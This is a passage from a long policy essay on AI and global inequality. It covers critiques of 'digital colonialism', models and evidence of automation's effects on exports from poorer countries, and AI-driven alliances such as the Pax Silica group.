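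Values in a model matter more if they influence the people who use it. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about culturally specific subjects, with and without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing and saved them less time than they saved the Americans. The experiment was small and can't show whether people's beliefs change after years of use. Still, it supports the concern Davis raised in an earlier speech, which Simmons reported in *PM warns on threat of 'digital colonisation'*, that digital colonisation is about "who decides what is true" as well as who owns the infrastructure.

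So far the influence is real but not compulsory. A colonial school could punish a child for speaking her own language, whereas a chatbot will try to answer in it. A user who dislikes one model's assumptions can switch to another, though a Chinese alternative to an American model may avoid subjects sensitive to the Chinese government.

### Objections to the word

One objection to the word is that nobody has conquered anyone. Couldry and Mejias, who defend it, reply that they are tracing continuities with the past and don't regard the present as a copy of it. The Apolitical article adds that a private company began British rule in India. But the East India Company had its own army, collected taxes and annexed territory, and no AI company does any of these things. Slobodian accepts that companies often came first but points out that states usually followed and took over. The precedent shows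 that a company can become a colonial ruler, which is a reason to watch for early signs that an AI company is becoming one.

Slobodian also objects that people get something real from digital services, including entertainment, contact with others and time saved on errands. Couldry and Mejias call this the "myth of convenience". He replies that the pleasures aren't only myths, and that a theory which ignores them can't explain why so few users want to leave. But he also describes colonialism as an exchange, however unequal, in which empires supplied goods that local people wanted. If so, the benefits of AI don't prove that "colonialism" is the wrong word, though they are a better argument against authors who describe colonialism as pure plunder.

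Slobodian points out that empires relied on local elites throughout their history. He calls them compradors, middlemen who supplied goods to a foreign power or governed on its behalf. Ministers in Kenya, Uganda and Brazil chose to sign health agreements or attract data centres, which seems to count against calling them victims, but a minister who signs a bad deal today could be acting as a comprador. The comparison is stronger for governments that voters can't remove, because a comprador depended on the foreign power for his position, while an elected minister depends at least partly on voters.

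Couldry and Mejias have more trouble with the fact that rich countries are dependent too. According to the Apolitical article, large American technology and pharmaceutical companies pay three-quarters of Ireland's corporate tax. Ireland is rich, and it deliberately attracted these companies with low taxes. Slobodian adds that more than half of Americans own shares in the big technology companies, directly or through pensions and funds, so many users profit from the collection of their own data. He suggests calling these users "digital creoles", people who are exploited but also benefit.

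Couldry and Mejias's theory can account for all of this because they apply it to people everywhere. They criticise Mirca Madianou's concept of "technocolonialism", which concerns humanitarian work in the Global South, for leaving unclear whether it covers disadvantaged people in rich countries. But if a Californian with a pension fund and a Kenyan without a bank account are both colonised, the word no longer describes a relation between countries. A theory limited to poor countries would keep that meaning, but its supporters would have to explain why a practice is colonial in Nairobi when the same practice in Los Angeles is not.

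Another complaint is that talk of colonialism overlooks China's conduct. This is fair criticism of Kwet, who wrote almost entirely about American companies and later argued that they have much more global power than Chinese ones. It is less fair to Salami, who raises concerns about Huawei's part in building Kenya's 4G network, or to CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism*, which criticises China's Digital Silk Road alongside American monopolies. Zimbabwe's agreement to supply images of its citizens' faces to a Chinese company is one of the clearest cases of data extraction.

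The word "colonialism" can also offend the people it is meant to defend. In 2017 the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial. He thought careless use of the word placed formerly colonised countries "outside change and agency", as if they could only be victims. *Decolonising “Data Colonialism” Propositions for Investigating the Realpolitik of Today’s Networked Ecology* (Calzati, 2021) similarly criticises Couldry and Mejias for using an idea of colonialism that is too detached from actual history. Some comparisons are hard to justify, such as the claim by Shoshana Zuboff, an American critic of the technology industry, that internet users "are the native peoples now", when most of them have lost no land or relatives.

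But much of the criticism of digital colonialism comes from formerly colonised countries. *An intellectual history of digital colonialism* (Nothias, 2025) credits digital rights activists in the Global South with helping to develop that criticism. When Davis speaks of ancestors who broke their chains, he is referring to his own country's history, so it would be odd to object that he insults the colonised by making the comparison.

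### Other names and other remedies

Other concepts could also describe these relations. Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, defined neocolonialism in 1965 as the condition of a state that looks sovereign while outsiders direct its economy and politics. The outsider need not be the former ruler, so the term could apply to American influence in Kenya, once a British colony. Dependency theorists blame a division of labour in which poor countries export raw materials and import finished goods. An economist who sees monopoly would blame a lack of competing suppliers, wherever the supplier and customer are.

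Zuboff uses the term "surveillance capitalism" for a system in which companies treat human experience as free raw material for predicting and influencing behaviour. She regards it as a recent distortion of American capitalism that laws could correct. Couldry and Mejias doubt that the solution is so easy, because they trace the problem back five centuries.

The choice between these terms matters most when a government has to decide what to do. For example, an American company, paid from American aid, might manage the records of every hospital in a country and use them to train a medical model that it sells worldwide.

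| Description | What is wrong | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Colonialism | Foreigners took what belonged to a people | Return the records, pay compensation and let communities control later use |
| Neocolonialism | The aid donor decides the country's policy | Find aid without conditions on software or data |
| Dependency | The country supplies raw data and buys back the finished model | Support local companies that can build the model |
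| Monopoly | The hospitals have only one supplier | Bring in rivals and make records easy to transfer |
| Surveillance capitalism | The company profits from patients' private lives | Ban any use of the records except for care |

These remedies can conflict. A ban on reusing patient records would protect patients but also stop a local company from training its own model on those records. A second supplier would probably lower the price, but if it were also American, the US government could still cut off both suppliers. A local company could also exploit patients as badly as a foreign one.

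No single term fits every case in the evidence. "Neocolonialism" describes the health agreements better than "colonialism" does, because the governments were independent but badly needed the aid. "Dependency" fits Congo's cobalt, and "monopoly" fits advanced chips, which even Germany can't make. "Colonialism" fits best where a community that lost its land or language under colonial rule now risks losing control of what remains, as the Māori fear will happen with recordings of their speech.

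*Governable Stacks against Digital Colonialism* (Schneider, 2022) argues that taking the word "colonialism" seriously means being ready to learn from earlier struggles against empires. Nation-states usually replaced empires, so Slobodian expects resistance to depend on governments that cooperate to protect their independence, as Asian and African states tried to do at the Bandung conference of 1955. In his UN speech, Davis called on countries that had profited from slavery to offer "truth, apology, restoration and development", which no privacy or competition law provides.

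Some people who use the word want much less. In August 2026 Sebastian Bastian, a minister in Davis's government, warned that foreign control of government computer systems could become "digital colonialism". The Tribune's *Sebas warns govt against modern ‘digital colonialism’* (2026) reports his concern that the Bahamas might be unable to audit those systems, get its data out of them or change supplier. A well-written contract could solve all three problems, if a country of about 400,000 people can get the supplier to sign it.

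## What does AI-driven automation do to trade between rich and poor countries?

Poor countries can escape dependency, as South Korea and Taiwan did from the 1960s by making clothes, shoes and later electronics for richer countries, where factory wages were far higher. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, call manufacturing for export the one development model that has proved enormously successful over the past fifty years. They recall that South Korea built factories after advisers told it to stick to growing rice. Korean companies won their first orders because their wages were low. Export earnings paid for imports and brought in taxes, while workers and managers learned new skills, until the companies could compete on more than price.

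India and the Philippines later did something similar with software and call centres. Both routes start with a wage gap large enough to attract foreign buyers. Automation could make that gap matter less, even if wages in poor countries stay low. Some production might then move back to the buyer's country, which economists call reshoring.

### How much is a low wage worth?

Suppose a good takes two hours of labour to make. Workers earn $25 an hour at home and $3 abroad, and shipping the good from abroad costs $2. New machines then cut the labour to 12 minutes and cost $2 per unit.

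| How the good is made | Cost if made at home | Cost if made abroad | Wages per unit if made abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $50.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| With machines | $7.00 | $4.60 | $0.60 |
| With machines that cost twice as much abroad | $7.00 | $6.60 | $0.60 |
| The same, plus a 10% tariff | $7.00 | $7.26 | $0.60 |

The machines shrink the foreign factory's cost advantage from $42 to $2.40, so other costs can now determine where production goes. Machines often cost more to run in a poor country, because interest rates are higher, spare parts take longer to arrive and power cuts leave equipment idle. If there is also a modest tariff, the home factory is cheaper by 26 cents.

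If AI made logistics and customs efficient enough to cut freight from $2 to $1, the last foreign price would drop to $6.16 and the orders would go abroad again. More automation would instead help the home factory. If machines cost the same everywhere and there is no tariff, producing at home is cheaper once the good needs less than about five and a half minutes of labour, because the freight then costs more than the low wage saves.

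Workers abroad can lose income even if the factory stays. Their pay per unit falls from $6 to 60 cents, so the factory would have to sell ten times as many units to keep total wages the same. A price cut of a little over 40% will rarely raise sales that much.

Low wages also discourage factories from buying the machines. According to the World Bank, automated cutting and sewing equipment has existed for decades, but garment makers in Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam seldom use it because labour is cheaper. If the machines in the example cost $6 a unit, the home factory would still install them and cut its cost to $11. The foreign factory would continue working by hand at $8 and would keep its customers until the machines became much cheaper.

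### Models in which poorer countries lose

Korinek and Stiglitz show how a technology can make the world richer but a country poorer. The poor country in their model owns no capital and exports simple goods made by hand. Rich countries combine these goods with capital to make what everyone consumes. World output is *Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1−α), where *K* is capital, *L* is labour and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The wage is (1 − α)*Y*/*L*. Since the poor country makes its exports with labour alone, its wage also measures its terms of trade, or how much it can import for each unit it exports.

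Automation raises α. Suppose α goes from 0.4 to 0.5 in a world with two units of capital for each unit of labour.

| | Capital per worker | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.79 |
| After, with the same capital | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| After capital has had time to grow | 3.59 | 1.89 | 0.95 |

Output rises by 7% at once, but the wage falls by 11%, and the poor country's income falls too. A small increase in α lowers the wage only when capital per worker is below *e*^(1/(1−α)), which is about 5.3 here. Above that level, labour is so scarce that workers gain more from the extra output than they lose from their smaller share.

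In the last row, the higher return on capital has led people to save and invest until the return is back to its old level, and the wage ends up 20% higher than before automation. We can't tell from the model how long this takes, and Korinek and Stiglitz give reasons why it might never happen. If production also needs land or minerals, whose supply can't grow, their owners may take all the gains. If machines can do everything a worker does, the wage can't stay above what it costs to use a machine instead.

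A government can tax people who gain from automation and compensate those who lose if both live in its country, but no government can do this when the gains are in California and the losses in Bangladesh. Korinek and Stiglitz also apply their argument to raw materials, since AI that helps the world use less oil would hurt countries that depend on selling it.

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), an International Monetary Fund paper by Alonso, Berg and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It models two countries that differ only in their general level of productivity. The richer one has higher wages, so it already uses more robots and gains more when robots improve. Better robots also raise the return on its other capital. If money can cross borders freely, investors move it out of the poorer country, whose output then falls for a time. In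 a version where robots replace only unskilled workers, the poorer country's terms of trade may worsen permanently. These results depend on robots being close substitutes for workers rather than mostly helping them.

The IMF's newer estimates are less bleak. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the world economy in which countries differ in how many jobs AI can affect, how well prepared they are, and whether they have access to the technology. In the model, AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income countries, so poor countries gain but still fall further behind. Better preparation and access would narrow the gap but not close it.

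In a related calculation, the World Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to poorer countries' slower adoption of AI and one-third to the fact that they have fewer jobs AI can affect. Governments can influence adoption, but the mix of jobs changes slowly.

### Models in which everyone trades more

The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) projects that AI could make world trade 34–37% larger by 2040 than it would otherwise be, or about 2% of extra growth a year. Most of this increase comes from assuming that AI makes trading cheaper, by helping with logistics, customs forms and translation, and makes workers more productive. A later WTO presentation, *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026), explains that the projections start from Aghion and Bunel's estimate of American productivity gains and adjust it for the tasks done in each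 sector and country. Their estimate is much higher than Acemoglu's, so using his would give a smaller increase in trade.

Trade can grow without narrowing the income gap between rich and poor countries. The WTO projects that if poorer countries make no special progress in catching up, incomes would rise by 14% in high-income countries and 8% in low-income ones. If poorer countries halve the gap in digital infrastructure and use AI more widely, incomes in low-income countries would rise by about 15%.

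A country that is slow to adopt AI can still benefit from it through cheaper imports. *AI Meets Trade*, a 2026 working paper, estimates that AI will add 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person in OECD and G20 members, or about 1% to 10% over a decade. The estimates leave out nearly all the poorest countries, though cheaper software and engineering advice should help them too, if they can earn the foreign currency to pay for it.

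The models' predictions differ mainly because they describe different kinds of exporter. In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the poor country can sell only work that machines can do. In the WTO's model, countries have many industries, and their workers can become more productive or change jobs. A country that earns most of its foreign currency from T-shirts is closer to the first, and Malaysia is closer to the second. None of these models allows for the runaway growth that Davidson considers.

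So far, the clearest effect of AI on trade has been growth in trade in the hardware used to build and run it. The World Bank reports that the WTO's category of AI-enabling goods, such as chips and servers, grew from 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% at the end of 2025. *Trade in AI-Related Products* (Waugh, 2026) puts AI-related products at 23% of American imports in 2025. Imports of these products grew by 73% in two years, while all other imports grew by 3%. AI-related products therefore accounted for about four-fifths of the growth in American imports. The US government exempted many of them from its tariffs.

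Among developing countries, China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand export the most AI-enabling goods. Low-income countries export hardly any. This trade depends on American companies building data centres at the present pace, so it is a less secure basis for development than clothing exports, since people buy clothes every year.

### What robots did to exporters

Industrial robots offer about three decades of evidence on whether automation in rich countries takes work from poorer ones. In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler compared Mexican districts between 2004 and 2014. Some districts exported goods that American factories were starting to make with robots, and others exported goods that robots had barely affected. One more robot for every thousand American workers reduced growth in exports per worker from Mexico to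 the United States by 6.7%.

The actual increase over the decade was about half that, which implies a loss of between 3% and 4%. American imports from Mexico nearly doubled in the same years, so robots only slowed the growth of trade. Overall employment in the affected districts did not fall, though manufacturing jobs disappeared where the work was easy to automate and increased elsewhere.

Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) covers a longer period, from 1990 to 2015, and finds a sizeable loss of Mexican jobs, especially among machine operators with little education. Kugler and colleagues (2020) matched Colombian social security records to the spread of robots in each American industry. They estimated that Colombia lost between 63,000 and 100,000 jobs to American robots from 2011 to 2016, less than half a percent of its workforce. Women, older workers and employees of small companies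 suffered most.

Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots seem to have done the opposite of reshoring. Stapleton and Webb, in *Automation, Trade and Multinational Activity* (2020), followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that those that adopted robots went on to import more from lower-income countries and open more subsidiaries there. Robots made them more productive, so they expanded and needed more parts. For example, if a company's imports per car fall by 20% but it sells 50% more cars, its total imports rise by 20%. The effect came mostly from companies that had not yet moved any production abroad. Those that already had foreign suppliers when they automated did not buy significantly more from them.

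The Spanish and Mexican results can both be true. A company with robots may grow by taking customers from a competitor without them, and that competitor then buys less from its foreign suppliers. Comparing companies with and without robots would count the first company's new orders as a gain from automation but miss the orders its competitor cancelled. The Mexican and Colombian studies measure what happened to whole districts and industries in the exporting country, so they are better evidence of whether poorer countries lost. They suggest small losses.

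These studies also compare poorer countries only with rich ones, but a garment maker in Bangladesh may have more to fear from China. Rising pay in China used to push simple manufacturing towards poorer countries. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. If Chinese factories can automate instead of moving, the orders may never leave China, and nobody would record this as reshoring. Korinek and Stiglitz think China could be among the winners from AI because it no longer relies on cheap labour.

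### Call centres, coders and freelancers

Services have no freight costs and seldom face tariffs, so automation can change where the work happens much faster than it can for goods. If a customer service worker costs $25 an hour in Ohio and $5 in Manila, outsourcing saves the client $20 an hour. If AI takes over nine-tenths of the work, outsourcing the rest saves only $2 for each hour of the original work, which may not justify managing a contractor overseas.

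The best evidence that this has begun comes from freelancers. *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) studied a large online marketplace where 91% of transactions cross a border. Most clients are in rich countries such as the United States and Australia, while many of the workers are in South Asia. Betai and Chen had an OpenAI model rate, 100 times per skill, how well generative AI could perform each of more than 2,700 skills. They then compared high-rated and low-rated skills before and after ChatGPT's release, using data from January 2022 to December 2024.

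For a skill with an average rating, contracts with workers in developing countries fell by 34% and their total value by 43%. (The presentation also gives 53% for the value, which looks like the same result in logarithms.) The number of active workers fell by 35%. Those who stayed got 37% fewer jobs, but each job paid 41% more, so their earnings didn't change significantly. The most successful 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Workers in rich countries saw no comparable decline.

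The method may exaggerate the total loss, because clients who stopped paying for proofreading may have spent some of the money on work that AI does badly. Freelance sites also sell small, separate tasks, such as translating one page, which are the easiest to give to a chatbot. By contrast, a bank that outsources its customer service signs a contract for several years and has to trust the supplier with its customers' records.

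That may be why evidence from larger markets is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence and International Trade in Services* (Bastos and Nayyar, 2026), cited by the World Bank, found no measurable effect of AI on the offshoring of services in American trade. The World Bank also cites a 2021 study by Stapleton and O'Kane, published before ChatGPT was released, which found that AI increased offshoring by making companies more productive. In South Asia, generative AI has reduced monthly job advertisements by about 20% in the white-collar occupations it can most easily replace, but the World Bank measured a fall of only 1.6% across all occupations. The effect was larger in multinational companies and their suppliers than in local firms, as one would expect if customers were taking back some of the work.

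Hiring across India's technology industry has slowed but not collapsed. Betai and Chen estimate that India has about 36% of the world market for outsourced computing and business services. Nasscom, the Indian industry's association, reported that technology companies added about 450,000 workers in the year to March 2022 and 126,000 in the year to March 2025, when they employed 5.8 million. In the later year, revenue grew by about 5% and employment by about 2%. Companies had hired unusually fast during the pandemic, and foreign clients later cut their budgets, so AI explains at most part of the slowdown.

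The Philippine outsourcing industry reports that its employment rose to about 1.8 million in 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, with revenue of $38 billion. The World Bank uses a lower figure of 1.3 million workers. AI assistants may have helped the industry at first. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% among one company's customer support workers, many of whom were in the Philippines. With that gain, a call centre could handle the same number of calls with 13% fewer people, or charge less and win more business.

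AI could also create new exporters. *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, a summary of a December 2024 talk at RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, presents generative AI as a tool that assists workers and helps them overcome language barriers. An accountant in Peru who writes poor English could use it to serve an American client. That would benefit Peru more than the Philippines, which wins much of its business because its workers speak English well.

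### Is 4.5% a small number?

The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, less than a third of the share in high-income ones. It also estimates that AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in poorer countries meaningfully more productive, close to the 18.7% in rich countries. On these numbers, the Bank is right that AI threatens fewer people in poorer countries for now.

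But the number of export jobs understates their importance. The outsourcing industry employs between 3% and 4% of the Philippines' roughly 49 million workers, depending on the count. Betai and Chen put its contribution at 7–11% of the country's output. If the whole industry disappeared, the Philippines would lose a smaller share of its jobs than the 4.5% average, but it would also lose a large part of the foreign currency it uses to pay for fuel and machinery.

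The World Bank found that knowledge-intensive services such as computing and finance provided only 2% of Kenya's jobs but 19% of its growth between 2006 and 2019. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also tried to become service exporters, in a region where some countries have youth unemployment above 25%. Many of these unemployed young people are educated, and such jobs would have been the obvious choice for them.

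Estimates based on existing jobs also leave out the jobs a country hoped to create. Ethiopia has few call-centre jobs for AI to destroy, but AI may prevent it from building a call-centre industry as the Philippines did. Across low- and middle-income countries, employment has been shifting towards the sectors that AI affects most. Another World Bank report warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which countries that are slow to adopt AI have fewer and fewer opportunities to create skilled, well-paid jobs.

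Poorer countries have lost fewer jobs to AI partly because their own companies use it less. In the World Bank's 2026 surveys, 24% of American firms used AI agents or automated processes with AI, compared with 10% of firms in six developing countries. This slower adoption protects a clerk in Lagos who works for a Nigerian company, but not a clerk in Manila who works for an American bank, because the bank decides whether to replace her.

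Despite these dangers, an AI tool that helps millions of farmers grow more maize could raise incomes by more than a call-centre industry would. But it might not bring in foreign currency or help local companies learn what foreign customers want. A government that relies on exports for both would need other sources.

### From chatbots to agents, and from robot arms to robots

Most of the evidence on services concerns chatbots. In 2023, a chatbot could draft a reply to a customer, but a person had to check the order, approve the refund and update the records. In late 2026, an AI agent can do all of this if the company gives it access to the right systems. Findings that AI makes call-centre workers more productive are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a company no longer needs a worker on each call. The fall in freelance contracts may be a better guide, because it shows what clients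 did when AI could complete a whole task.

*The Impact of AI on Global Knowledge Work* (Ide and Talamas, 2025) models two economies. Before AI, the advanced economy specialises in solving difficult problems and the emerging economy does routine office work. AI then turns computing power into agents that are perfect substitutes for people with a certain level of knowledge. IESE (2026), the business school where Ide teaches, explains that this could reverse the offshoring of routine service jobs, depending on how AI develops. But real agents still make mistakes that a person has to catch, and that checking could be done more cheaply in Manila than in Ohio.

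Indian software companies may have a better chance than call centres, because they can use AI agents too. A company that charges by the hour loses revenue when a project takes a tenth of the time, but one that charges for finished software can keep part of the saving, at least until competitors lower their prices. It would still have to pay for the AI models, many of them American, and it would need far fewer programmers. India's software exports could remain steady even as the industry stopped providing careers for hundreds of thousands of graduates a year.

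The evidence on robots is older still. Most of the machines in the Mexican and Colombian studies were arms that repeated a programmed movement, often in car factories. They did little to threaten clothing manufacturing, because cloth bends and slips in ways that are hard to program for. The difficulty of automating such work has protected countries such as Bangladesh, but robots that run on general-purpose AI models can handle more variety.

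In the World Bank's scenarios, AI could affect about 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035 if it spreads gradually to more occupations, and more than 50% if it can also do manual work. The Bank considers the gradual scenario more likely. Both figures include jobs where AI helps workers as well as jobs where it replaces them. Robots that can sew shirts would replace workers earning $3 an hour only if they did the work for less.

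If robots eventually did all the work, the good in the example would cost $2 at home and $4 abroad, and low wages would no longer give exporters an advantage. They would need another one, such as cheap electricity, duty-free access to a large market or nearby minerals like Indonesia's nickel. Bangladesh has no comparable resource, and its population is larger than that of almost any country that has one.

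## Are alliances and trade blocs breaking up or regrouping around AI?

Alliances and trade blocs rest partly on what countries need from each other. AI and robots weaken some of these needs and strengthen others, so a few partners are becoming more valuable to the large powers while others may become less so. For example, if AI takes over the office work that Filipinos do for American companies, the United States will have one less reason to care what happens to the Philippines. It will still have other reasons, including a defence treaty dating from 1951, American forces' access to nine Philippine military sites, and the closeness of the northernmost Philippine islands to Taiwan.

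### What does a large power need from its partners?

| Need | Likely effect of AI and robots | Examples of partners affected |
|---|---|---|
| Routine office work | Weaker | Philippines, India |
| Ordinary factory work | Weaker once robots are cheap | Mexico, Vietnam |
| Customers | Stronger for AI products | India, the European Union |
| Advanced chips and the machines that make them | Stronger for now | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
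| Minerals | Stronger where the alternative is China | Australia, Chile |
| Electricity and land for data centres | Stronger | United Arab Emirates, Norway |
| Military bases | Mostly unchanged | Philippines, Japan |

AI makes a large customer base more important because a model costs about as much to train for 50 million users as for 500 million. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone, because China has a protected home market and vast production capacity. It proposes that allies reserve some parts of their technology markets for suppliers outside China. India would be valuable to a group of allies like this as a buyer, even if its programmers lost their American contracts to AI.

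Chips also make partners more valuable. *Why America wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, places TSMC within the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from America and its allies. America shares that advantage with its allies, since the most advanced lithography machines are Dutch. If robots could one day build such machines in Arizona, America's need for these partners would fade as well.

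A data centre abroad gives a large power something new to protect. American companies are putting chips in the Gulf, where electricity is cheap, but the war in Iran has shown that this is risky. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the construction of AI data centres, but could slow it and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

To see how these changes could affect a commitment, suppose a partner brings a large power $12 billion a year in benefits, with $5 billion from cheap services and goods and $7 billion from bases and minerals. Defending the partner costs $10 billion a year. If AI cuts the first benefit to $1 billion, the total falls to $8 billion, which is less than the cost of defence. If the partner then hosts data centres worth $3 billion a year to the large power, the total rises to $11 billion and again exceeds that cost.

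This calculation shows how a gradual loss of usefulness could end a commitment quite suddenly, and why a country that sells mainly labour might offer land or minerals before that happens. Governments don't keep such accounts, though. They also care about shared values, and they know that dropping one ally would make the others look for new protectors.

The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1984 that allies fear both abandonment and being dragged into a partner's quarrels. A country whose workers AI can replace has more reason to fear abandonment. For the Netherlands, the greater worry is being dragged into a quarrel, because both the United States and China want its lithography machines.

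There is no clear case yet of a large power abandoning a partner because AI has replaced the partner's workers. It is easier to observe where AI increases large powers' need for partners, because the United States has built a diplomatic group around those needs.

### Pax Silica

Seven governments signed the *Pax Silica Declaration* in Washington on 12 December 2025: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group aims to secure the AI supply chain and reduce its members' dependence on China. Its name means "silicon peace" and imitates the Pax Romana. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have energy and capital to offer, joined in January 2026, and India followed in February. Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway signed in the spring.

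Jacob Helberg, the American undersecretary of state who designed the initiative, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that America must make "American-led systems" the global default, and that its opponents were using dependency "as a leash". New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* reports that he told Congress the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do". Helberg was warning about China, but a country that runs all its AI on American systems would be open to the same kind of pressure from the United States.

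The European Union, Germany and Greece joined Pax Silica in late June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade report that relies on the Financial Times. It also lists the Netherlands, which had taken part since December without signing. Less than two weeks earlier, the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos under an American order. European governments may have concluded that joining would make another cut-off less likely.

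France objected to Pax Silica, calling it an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for the Chinese state-run Global Times, which has an interest in encouraging European doubts about America, but the objection is consistent with France's long-standing wish for European technology that Washington can't control.

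#### How many members does it have?

Published counts of Pax Silica's membership range from seven to 35. The Atlantic Council's early assessment, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026), gives 11 signatories. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* gives 24 members in June. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The counts differ mainly because they were taken at different times and cover different documents.

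| When | Number | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | Governments that signed at the first meeting |
| Early 2026 | 11 | Probably the seven, plus Qatar, the Emirates, India and the Netherlands |
| June 2026 | 24 | Members, by Helberg's count |
| After the June summit | 26 | Bean's 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan |
| June 2026 | 35 | Signers of a separate statement on AI's opportunities |
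| November 2026 | 10 | Signers of the San Francisco Declaration |

Taiwan took part in the first summit but doesn't appear in most lists of signatories. The 35 include governments that never joined Pax Silica.

#### What have the members promised?

Members have promised very little. In the declaration they "encourage", "believe", "support" and "seek". They come closest to a commitment when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no deadline, budget or penalty, and doesn't mention China. According to Tao, the European Commission has confirmed that the text isn't legally binding.

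The wording has also changed. The version in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* includes a sentence recalling President Trump's call for America to lead a new era of economic diplomacy. A later copy on a Lithuanian government website omits that sentence, and the omission probably made the text easier for European governments to accept.

Ten members, the original seven plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, met again on 15 November 2026 and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes plans for five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology protection. The meeting was a "Founders Retreat", so the absence of Germany and the European Union isn't evidence that they were losing interest.

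The funding is small and uncertain. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times found no record of how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The five largest American technology investors spend that much in about three hours. The State Department has also offered up to $50 million for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama. (Bean writes $50 billion, apparently by mistake.) Approved shippers would prove cryptographically what they were sending and pass through customs faster.

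The Panama project could matter more than its budget suggests. Bean notes that tracking shipments as they move could help enforce export controls on chips. Whoever runs the system would learn a lot about other countries' trade and help decide which companies count as trusted. That would be the start of the kind of hub Farrell and Newman describe, though each government would still make its own customs decisions.

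Members have planned an industrial park of about 4,000 acres in the Philippines for AI and electronics. Joshua Bingcang, head of the Philippine agency responsible for the site, said in May 2026 that the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that the Philippines had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. Farmers' groups fear losing their land, and other critics say the park could become a target in a war over Taiwan, an example of Snyder's second fear. Bean lists lower labour costs among the site's attractions, so a project designed for the AI economy still has some use for cheap workers.

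Singapore's experience shows how little protection membership gives. Singapore, a founding member, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, endorsing cooperation on AI supply chains. The American announcement of the new chip rule has the same date, and the rule soon led Nvidia to halt server shipments to Singapore.

#### Did dependence make them sign?

The World Bank looked at 14 governments and found that signatories tend to depend on the United States more than it depends on them. *AI's Political Impact* counts a country as having defence ties with the United States if it hosts or gives access to an American military base, has a framework agreement on defence cooperation, or has a defence pact. For trade, the Bank checks whether the United States is among a signatory's five largest export markets, and whether the signatory is among America's five largest.

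The trade comparison would look unequal for almost any group of countries, because all 14 signatories could have the United States among their top five markets, but at most five of them could be in America's top five. Canada and Mexico also don't fit the theory, because they send most of their exports to the United States but haven't joined. Bean reports that critics fault the initiative for excluding them. Dependence may explain why a government accepts an invitation, but membership also depends on whom the United States invites. The Bank itself says that some countries may simply have wanted investment.

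### The American and Chinese offers

The American AI Exports Program, created by executive order in July 2025, relies on groups of companies to propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. A buyer gets a working system quickly but has to go back to American suppliers for each replacement.

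China can offer few advanced chips through its Digital Silk Road because Huawei's output is so small. Its offer is stronger in telecoms equipment and open-weight models, and now includes a diplomatic organisation.

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN secretary-general attended the signing, but the organization is outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes.

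The founders of China's World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. No African country had joined Pax Silica by November 2026, not even Congo, which has its own minerals agreement with Washington. China's organisation has a firmer legal form than Pax Silica because a treaty created it, but such a treaty need not require members to buy Chinese equipment or refuse American equipment.

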